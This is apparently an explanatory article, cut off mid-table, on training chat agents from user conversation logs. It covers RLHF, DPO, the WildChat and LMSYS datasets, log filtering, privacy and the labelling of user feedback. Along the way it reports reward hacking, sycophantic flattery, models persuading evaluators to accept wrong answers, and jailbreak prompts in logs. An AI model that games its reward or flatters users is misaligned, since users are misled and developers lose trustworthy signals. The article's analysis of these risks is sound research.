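# Training chat agents on real conversations: reinforcement learning from user logs, and the risks of rewarding human-likeness

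## What it means to train a chat agent on conversations

A chat agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, is a language model that a developer has deployed to hold conversations with people. Each conversation leaves a log of the user's messages, the agent's replies and any reactions the user attached, such as a thumbs-up or a heart emoji. Developers have mostly trained their agents on example replies and judgements of quality that they paid people to produce. More recently, several research groups, some of them inside companies with very large user bases, have tried to train agents on conversation logs, treating a user's correction, complaint or heart as a judgement of the agent's reply.

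### From text predictor to chat agent

Training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage in the making of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pre-training, plus two much shorter stages on selected material and long documents. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions like it, since web pages do both.

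Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a chat agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees prompts together with good replies and learns to write similar ones, again by next-token prediction. It then learns from comparisons or scores. Olmo 3 goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), explained below, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing a learned judge of quality with a fixed rule-based checker. The checker might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, with about 47 days for pre-training and 9 for everything after. In a pipeline like this one, user feedback would be used during those last 9 days.

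### Conversation, reply and reward

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, which predates language models. A learner finds itself in some state, takes an action and receives a reward; its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the translation. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the whole reply is a trajectory. Write $x$ for the conversation up to the user's latest message and $y$ for the reply. The policy $\pi$ then gives the reply a probability that is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

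$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) add a third letter, $o$, for the user's next message after the reply, called the follow-up message. They call the triple $(x, y, o)$ a single interaction. If the user writes back four times, the conversation gives four interactions, each with a longer history than the one before.

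The reward is a number $r(x, y)$ that represents how good the reply is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Each episode started with a randomly drawn prompt and ended after the model wrote one reply and received one reward. Nothing that happens later in the conversation affects that reward. If a reply misleads the user into an hour of wasted work, the reward reflects that only if whoever scored the reply foresaw it.

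### Training on annotators' comparisons

The reward is based on human comparisons because people are poor at giving consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed this in early trials and asked paid annotators to pick the best of four continuations instead. Ouyang and colleagues did much the same on a larger scale. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them written instructions, and had them write example replies and rank sets of four to nine machine-written ones. About 13,000 prompts were used for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the rankings. Two contractors agreed on which of two replies was better about 73 percent of the time, so even a careful procedure gives noisy labels.

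To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model is a second network, usually a copy of the language model changed to output a single number, the reward, for each reply. Only the difference between two replies' rewards affects the predicted probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Equal rewards give each reply a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply 73 percent, and a lead of two gives it 88 percent. Developers train the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. Ouyang and colleagues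 found that such models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose choices they were trained on.

The policy then trains against the reward model. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the replies that scored well. Left alone, this process drifts into strange text, so the objective carries a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

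$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. If the policy becomes three times as likely as the reference model to write a particular reply, the penalty subtracts $\beta \times \ln 3$, or about $1.1\beta$ reward points, each time the policy writes it. Ziegler and colleagues say the term keeps replies varied and within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the annotators had not been asked to judge.

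Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The reward model is a proxy for what the developer cares about, and the policy can learn to raise the proxy's score without serving the developer's purpose. This is called reward hacking. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines it strictly, as the measured reward going up while the true objective goes down, and cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is immune only if either it or the true objective is constant. The theorem establishes that exploits exist, but whether training finds them depends on how strongly it optimises the proxy. Ziegler and colleagues reported a mild case in 2019. Their summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source,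 apparently because some annotators used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Annotators preferred the copies even to human-written summaries. In chat agents, the usual symptoms are padding and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) traces both to reward models that score surface features correlated with quality.

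### Direct preference optimisation, with one pair worked through

PPO training is laborious, with several large networks running at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. The KL-penalised objective has a known best solution: the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

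$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for two replies to the same conversation, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, with no separate reward model:

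$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and an annotator prefers a single-sentence reply to one of three paragraphs. The reference model assigns the short reply a probability of 0.02 and the long one 0.04, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Real replies have much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios enter the formula. When training starts, the policy matches the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$.

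After some updates, the policy gives the sentence a probability of 0.03 and the long reply 0.02. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693. Half the difference between the logarithms is 0.549, $\sigma(0.549)$ is 0.63, and the loss drops to 0.46. The table also includes a policy that moved the wrong way.

| Policy | Sentence | Long reply | Implied chance that the sentence is preferred | Loss | Weight of next update |
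|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After useful updates | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| After moving the wrong way | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The last column is the factor by which DPO scales each update. The update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

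The formula rewards only relative change. If the policy had lowered the probability of the sentence to 0.015 and that of the long reply to 0.01, the loss would also be 0.46, even though both replies had become less likely and the lost probability had gone to replies that no annotator ever saw. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. To bring the implied chance up to 0.9, the policy must shift the two replies against each other by a factor of 81 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. Over two replies of 200 tokens each, the larger factor amounts to only about 6 percent more probability per token in one and 5 percent less in the other.

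Preference pairs no longer have to come from paid people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers built 125,000 of their DPO pairs with a heuristic, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge another 125,000, and added 10,000 multi-turn pairs of synthetic or self-generated conversation. So the current alternative to learning from users is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies in place of a person.

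### Why developers want logs, and what logs lack

Users have long supplied the requests used in training. Most of the InstructGPT prompts were ones that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. These requests differed from academic test sets in that about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were for classification and question answering. On customers' prompts, contractors rated GPT-3 models that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on public academic datasets slightly lower than the model fine-tuned only on the contractors' own demonstrations. But the contractors had not written the prompts they were judging, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a contractor might misread what the user had wanted. They described the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

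Researchers who train on logs want to close that gap. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart reactions in the Meta AI app. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they argue that experts following a guideline do not represent the priorities of everyday users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that the volume of annotated data depends on the labelling budget, whereas logs grow with use. They also claim that logs are more diverse. WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, scored 0.865 on a measure of how much sampled requests differ in meaning, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two standard annotated datasets. The lead over the higher-scoring of the two is slight, and the argument about volume seems stronger.

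Training on logs gives up the experimental control that annotation provides. An annotator compares two replies to the same conversation and chooses one, but a log normally holds only one reply per conversation. If one user writes "thanks" and another complains, the difference may be due to the replies, the requests or the users. DPO also needs both replies to answer the same prompt $x$, because otherwise the normalizing term $Z(x)$ does not cancel. Running DPO on logs therefore requires creating the missing reply, for instance by having the model rewrite the one the user complained about.

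Contractors also get instructions that users don't. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to consider truthfulness and possible harm as well as the wording of the request. Users have no duty to be fair or even consistent, and the noise Jin and colleagues had to filter included harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's own earlier request.

Learning is on-policy when the model trains on replies it has just written, and off-policy when the replies come from another model or an older version. Many papers conflate this with the similar distinction between online training, which keeps gathering new data, and offline training, which uses a fixed dataset. Zhao and colleagues separate the two, using "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe who produced the replies. Public logs are off-policy for nearly everyone. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so a user may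 be complaining about a mistake that the model being trained might never make. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that an unbiased correction would need the original models' token probabilities, which the dataset lacks, so they optimise a biased substitute. Jin and colleagues regenerated the agent's side of WildChat with Llama, Meta's open model, but the users had written their messages in response to ChatGPT. A company training on its own logs has a milder form of the problem, because an earlier version of its model wrote the replies.

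Training on replies the current model did not write can give worse results, and the size of the loss is partly known. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat requests, using a reward model to score replies. Before this training, the model won 27.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares replies. DPO on replies the model had written before training began raised this to 53.2 percent, and DPO on continually refreshed replies raised it to 83.1 percent. Refreshing only every ten steps did almost as well, at 81.6 percent. A different judge model gave lower figures in a broadly similar order. The older replies in this experiment came from an earlier copy of the same model, and replies from a different model may be worse still. In the multilingual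 experiments of *CroCo* (2026), DPO on another model's output gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often brought little or no gain. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that another model's replies can show the model being trained behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce.

### Which of these methods are reinforcement learning

In the strict sense, reinforcement learning means that a policy acts, receives a reward for its own action, and changes to get more reward. PPO fits this definition, as does GRPO, a more recent algorithm that scores a group of replies to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. DPO on a fixed set of pairs does not, because the policy generates no replies to be scored during training, and Rafailov and colleagues call the method "RL-free". Others use the term more loosely. Jin and colleagues speak of "RL methods such as DPO", and *OffSeeker*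 (2026), a paper on research agents, calls DPO "a widely used offline RL method". The looser usage has some justification, because DPO aims at the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective. But titles that mention reinforcement learning from user conversations can hide the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

| Method | Replies it trains on | Source of the signal | Strictly reinforcement learning? |
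|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with PPO (Ouyang and colleagues) | Fresh, from the policy | Reward model fitted to contractors' rankings | Yes |
| User-guided rewrites (Jin and colleagues) | Fixed pairs: a reply and its rewrite | Users' corrections | No; DPO on fixed data |
| User-based rewards (Jin and colleagues) | Fresh, from the policy | Reward model given a summary of the user's preferences | Nearly; fresh scored replies, but DPO's loss |
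| Reinforcement learning from user feedback (Han and colleagues) | Fresh, best of four | Reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety | Yes in substance; the policy trains on its best-scored replies |
| Self-distillation, live version (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Fresh, from the policy | How the follow-up message shifts the model's own token probabilities | Yes, read as a policy gradient |
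| Self-distillation on WildChat (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Logged replies by other models | The same shift | No; an off-policy approximation |

The difference affects risk as well as terminology. When a policy is trained by repeatedly generating new replies and having them scored, it can learn to produce replies that score well because of a flaw in the scorer. Training on fixed pairs makes this much less likely, though the pairs can introduce a bias of their own.

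### Approval, benefit and human resemblance

All of these methods raise some measured quantity, but the literature on user feedback tends to conflate quantities that can differ, such as user approval, later benefit to the user, and human-likeness. Suppose a user asks whether a plan to open a café is sound. Warm praise may get a heart. A reply pointing out that the rent exceeds the likely takings may get no reaction or an irritated answer, yet the user may be glad of it a year later. A third reply might open with "oh wow, my cousin tried this" and read exactly like a message from a friend, even though the agent has no cousin and the advice may be poor.

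Reactions record momentary approval, and only from users who react. Han and colleagues call a heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Logs contain little evidence of what serves users on reflection, because outcomes such as whether a user's café fails come long after the conversation. Training on approval can widen the gap between what users approve of and what serves them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive, so that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known case from a live product. Sycophancy can also rise without user reactions. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage, whose pairs came from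 heuristics and models.

Researchers can also measure resemblance to a human speaker separately. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared machine-written answers with real ones from a question-and-answer platform, without knowing which was which. They were asked which answer looked more like a real user's work, a test of perceived human-likeness, and which they would prefer to like or endorse, and were told to treat the two judgements as separate. A developer who trains on endorsements may also get a more human-sounding agent, or may get one that people endorse but would never mistake for a person.

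## Collecting and filtering conversation logs

The companies that run popular chat agents hold the largest conversation logs and rarely publish them. Outside researchers who train on logs rely on a few public collections, especially WildChat. The users in these collections differ from the general public in ways that affect what a model can learn from them, and filtering the logs introduces more biases.

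### Who contributed, and on what terms

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by running two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept two notices before they could type anything. The first listed what the service would collect and the permitted uses, including research and product development. The second asked specifically for consent to publication.

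Consent was lighter for *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, where visitors consented by accepting a website's terms of use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations from this free site, where people could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

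In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that users had already published as links on five commercial services. Users who post a link have agreed to let strangers read the conversation, but not necessarily to its use in training. Public sharing probably also favours conversations that went unusually well or were unusually funny. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes another collection, ShareLM, as a unified set drawn from several sources.

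| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 142,808 |
| Contributors | 204,736 IP addresses | 210,479 IP addresses | People who shared links |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Languages reported | 68 | 154 | 95 |
| Models that replied | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; about half the conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
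| Contents of a record | Text, time, country and state, hashed IP address, browser and language settings | Text, model name, language tag, moderation result, redaction flag | Text, with citations, reasoning traces and code |

The language counts are not comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. By that standard, LMSYS-Chat-1M has 65. English accounts for 53 percent of the turns in WildChat and 78 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareChat is skewed toward ChatGPT, which supplied 94,086 of the 129,584 conversations that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted in a language-filtered release. Only 911 came from Claude.

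A later, larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as OpenAI's o1. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares it with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, grouped by how many days they were active. WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up about 22 percent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 percent in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5 percent in WildChat and 5.1 percent in Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson think these differences probably arise because WildChat's chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face.

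Rebalancing the topics would not remove the differences between collections of conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to guess which of seven collections a conversation came from. Even with the agent's replies hidden and redaction marks deleted, it was right 53 percent of the time, against 14 percent for random guessing. When they selected WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations to match in topic, purpose, pattern of follow-ups and length, accuracy on that pair fell only from 78.7 to 74.9 percent. So the two groups of users write differently in ways that the usual categories miss, and a model that learns from one group's reactions may not suit the other.

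### What each filter removes

**Personal data.** Zhao and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's redaction framework, along with name-recognition software and their own rules, to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. They list ten languages that these tools covered, so personal data in other languages may be less well protected. In English samples, Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2 percent of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, but redaction placeholders in only 0.8 percent of WildChat's. The tools probably differ in how aggressively they redact, since the gap seems too large to come from what users disclosed. Heavy redaction can make logs less useful for training. If a user complains that the agent confused two characters in a story, and both names have become placeholders, the complaint may no longer make sense.

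**Duplicates and automated prompts.** Zheng and colleagues deliberately left duplicates and automated prompts in their dataset. When they sorted a sample of prompts into 20 clusters, two contained many near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted by script. The topic map in *WildVis* (2024) shows that WildChat has a large cluster of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Jin and colleagues removed those requests and dropped every user with more than 100 conversations, reasoning that such users are often programs.

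A few IP addresses can account for much of a log. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses that had more than 161 conversations or were linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed about 0.2 percent of addresses (3,099) and about 21 percent of conversations (677,000). The filter missed huge spikes of templated translation and text-labelling requests in later months of WildChat-4.8M, so they also cut off their main analysis at September 2024.

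Filtering can be biased against heavy users and people on shared networks, such as a university's. Removing duplicates can also discard feedback. A user who sends the same request twice in one conversation is often dissatisfied with the first reply, so it makes more sense to remove repeats across conversations than within them.

**Other languages.** Many researchers keep only English conversations because their classifiers and judges work best in English. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept 478,498 of 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts at this step. The filter removes most of the Russian and Chinese conversations that distinguish WildChat from similar datasets. Jin and colleagues also kept only English.

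**Toxic content and jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick an agent into producing something its developer trained it to refuse. WildChat contains many, often copied word for word from the internet. One appears 2,337 times, from 531 users. These conversations are a hazard for any method that uses users' reactions as feedback, because a user may be delighted to get forbidden material and may complain about a refusal. Training on those reactions would reward the agent for complying and penalize it for refusing.

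Automatic detection of toxic messages is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over WildChat's user turns. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12 percent and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. Manual checks showed that most turns flagged by just one tool really were toxic, so a developer who used OpenAI's tool alone would miss about two-fifths of the turns that the two tools flagged between them. Zheng and colleagues built a small test mostly from toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had missed. The next version scored 0.36 on it, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The amount flagged also depends on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 on Detoxify's scale as toxic, while *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* removed only conversations above 0.7.

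About 88 percent of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat were sexual. A toxicity filter therefore mostly removes erotic writing, and probably some questions about health or relationships. It also removes examples of users reacting to refusals, which a developer might want for training a model to refuse more gracefully. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft-led project, turned user complaints in WildChat into preference pairs. As a second safeguard, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the preferred replies to be safe whatever the user seemed to want.

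Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations because they wanted to summarise each user's preferences in a persona. LMSYS-Chat-1M is poorly suited to this because, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out, it has little metadata about users. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, with a fixed code replacing each address, but these don't reliably identify individuals. Two housemates may share an address, and a commuter may use three in a day. Zhao and colleagues also saw addresses change in the middle of a conversation. Some personas may therefore combine the preferences of several people or draw on only some of one person's conversations.

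The filter also removes most addresses. After the exclusions described above, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 each, so at most about a fifth of the addresses can have contributed three or more. The filter excludes people who tried the agent once, disliked it and left, whose opinions would have been useful.

Jin and colleagues also dropped conversations of more than ten turns to keep the training data focused. Only 3.7 percent of WildChat conversations are that long, but they include some of the richest in feedback. Jin and colleagues found that 83 percent of user messages after the fifth turn are renewed attempts that contain feedback.

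**Conversations that contain feedback.** This last step removes the most conversations. About 59 percent of WildChat conversations have a single turn, so they have no follow-up message to learn from. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations, and it found them in about 12.8 percent. Of these, 13,582 contained a complaint or correction and 5,447 contained praise or another sign of satisfaction. The remaining data over-represents users who object when something goes wrong. It misses users who fix the agent's mistakes without saying so and, more worryingly, users who believe a wrong answer.

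### Two tests of whether filtering matters

Jin and colleagues at Meta used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer rewrites guided by users' criticism over the original replies. Without quality filtering of the rewrites, the model gained only 2.5 points on a test built from held-out WildChat users and 3.3 points on an average of two standard benchmarks. With filtering, the stated gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points, though the paper's results tables imply about 22 points on both. The exact figures are uncertain, but the gains were much larger with filtering in either case.

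Both versions in this experiment used conversations that had already passed the language, history and feedback filters. The experiment removed only a later stage, in which a reward model scored the original reply and the rewrite. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if it scored below the original. They also discarded pairs in which the original was short or scored very badly, or in which the two scores were far apart, because such pairs often come from unclear requests. As a side effect, these rules throw out complaints about short wrong answers and some cases where the user's correction helped most.

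The filter thus keeps only pairs on which the user and the reward model agree, so part of the gain may come from the reward model's preferences. In a control that supports this reading, Jin and colleagues had the model write new replies without the user's criticism and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. On the standard benchmarks, this version scored within about a point of the version given the criticism, but it did clearly worse on the WildChat users.

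Kleine Buening and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, tested training on data closer to raw logs. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with their self-distillation method, which learns from how a follow-up message changes the model's own probabilities. One run used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the subset of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback. Another used the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

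| Benchmark | Before training | Curated WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Curation helped on every benchmark, but the random conversations did little harm. They lowered the score on hard prompts by 0.6 points, a drop small enough that another random sample might not reproduce it. On AlpacaEval, the random data produced just over half the gain of the curated data, whereas the unfiltered rewrites in the Meta experiment produced between a tenth and a fifth of the gain from filtered ones.

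The most likely explanation is that the methods handle useless follow-up messages differently. Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague and then, without commenting on it, asks what 27 times 4 is. If a classifier mistakes the second message for feedback, the rewriting method revises the email to respond to the arithmetic question and labels the new version as better. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so this pair affects the model as much as a good one. Under self-distillation, the arithmetic question barely changes how likely each word of the email is, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this example, with changes close to zero throughout the email.

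This protects only against irrelevant messages. A message that pushes for a dishonest reply is highly relevant, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. The two experiments also differ in model, benchmarks and size of gain, and neither group ran the other's filter. Still, a developer who trains on generated rewrites probably needs to check them, while one who uses self-distillation can probably be less strict about relevance but not about safety.

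Filtering matters less when the aim is to imitate a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on raw WildChat replies. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test graded by GPT-4, slightly above the comparable Vicuna model's 6.13. In a comparison of two selections from their own logs, Zheng and colleagues found that replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced a better model than replies from open models that users had voted for. This suggests that in 2023 the source of a reply mattered more than whether a user had liked it, although the set of open-model replies was also smaller.

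### Many users or many conversations

Because the filters remove so much data, it matters whether what remains comes from many people. The rewrites in Jin and colleagues' study came from 1,268 users, equivalent to about 0.6 percent of the addresses in WildChat. For comparison, they built training sets of the same size from 10 users with many conversations each. The model trained on the larger group of users won more often on the WildChat test and gained more from additional data.

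The direction of this result is plausible, since ten people have a limited range of tastes and requests. But users with that many conversations may differ in other ways, such as by sending repetitive or partly automated prompts, and the experiment does not separate this from the number of users. It also compares two extremes, so it does not show whether 100,000 users would be much better than 1,268. For a developer with a fixed budget, the finding is a reason to cap how much any one user contributes.

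### Privacy

Building a persona requires linking one user's conversations, which can also reveal who the user is. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can trace a WildChat conversation to an individual, because they released only hashed IP addresses and locations no finer than a state. But in the same paper they acknowledge that researchers could use the hashed address and browser details to link conversations by the same user. This weakens their argument considerably, because linked conversations may identify a person whom no single one would. For example, one may mention a small employer, another a rare illness and a third a daughter's school. Hashing doesn't fully protect the addresses either. The older and still common IPv4 format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so unless the hash involves a secret key, anyone can hash every address and look up the match.

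Consent has limits too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of stories in WildChat, relies on the fact that users agreed twice, but acknowledges that some risk to them may remain. A user who pastes in a colleague's email cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. Few people who agree to publication can foresee what later tools will extract from their conversations.

Training adds a separate risk, because language models can memorise passages and reproduce them. A phone number that escaped redaction could appear in another user's conversation. Zheng and colleagues suggest using LMSYS-Chat-1M for privacy research and cite earlier work on extracting training data from language models. Deleting a record from a dataset is far easier than removing it from a trained model, so developers need to redact logs before training, or before every update if the agent learns continuously from live conversations.

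Companies can reduce the risk of exposure by keeping logs in-house. For the Copilot comparison, Microsoft automatically removed details such as email addresses and financial information, and Hicke and Tomlinson reported only aggregates over more than 200 users. They could not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the Copilot half of the study. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance wherever developers train on user interactions. Their own experiments avoided most of these problems by using public data and simulated users, but a company that applied the method to its customers would face all of them.

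## Labelling how users react

A filtered log still contains no rewards. To assign them, a developer has to decide which user reactions count as approval, which as disapproval and which reveal nothing about the reply. This is hard because few users rate replies, and many messages that look like complaints are just the next step in a task.

### Signals from deliberate to incidental

Ratings are the most deliberate signal. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google developers. The 372 people in their sample sent about 36,000 messages over nine weeks but rated only about 200 replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues think users have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate replies. Poor design probably contributes too. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues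 (2026) reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products and often found unclear wording and controls that were hard to find.

Users also react in their messages. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) checked 223 multi-turn English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M by hand and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine of the 101 cases were positive. The table lists signals roughly from most to least deliberate.

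| Signal | Known frequency | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and hearts | Thumbs on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations (Nam and colleagues) | Few users give them, and they come without a reason |
| Correction or complaint | 31 cases in 223 conversations (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | The user may be wrong, or may have changed the request |
| Rephrased or repeated request | 37 cases in the same 223 | The user may simply want more of the same |
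| Request for clarification | 24 cases in the same 223 | A good reply can also prompt further questions |
| Thanks or praise | 9 cases in the same 223 | It may be politeness, or delight at a successful jailbreak |
| Copying the reply | Unknown | The user may be copying a faulty reply in order to repair it |
| Leaving or changing the subject | Every conversation ends | The user may be satisfied or may have given up |
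| Mouse movement and gaze | Continuous, if the developer records them | Slow reading may mean interest or confusion |

### How a language model labels follow-up messages

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so researchers give a language model a list of categories and have it classify each message. Jin and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups | Example |
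|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% | | "give me 20 ideas for themes for a summer camp" |
| New request | 40.40% | 55% | A request for a poem, after the user has only said "hi" |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 7% | "give me 20 more" |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | 2% | "Thank you" |

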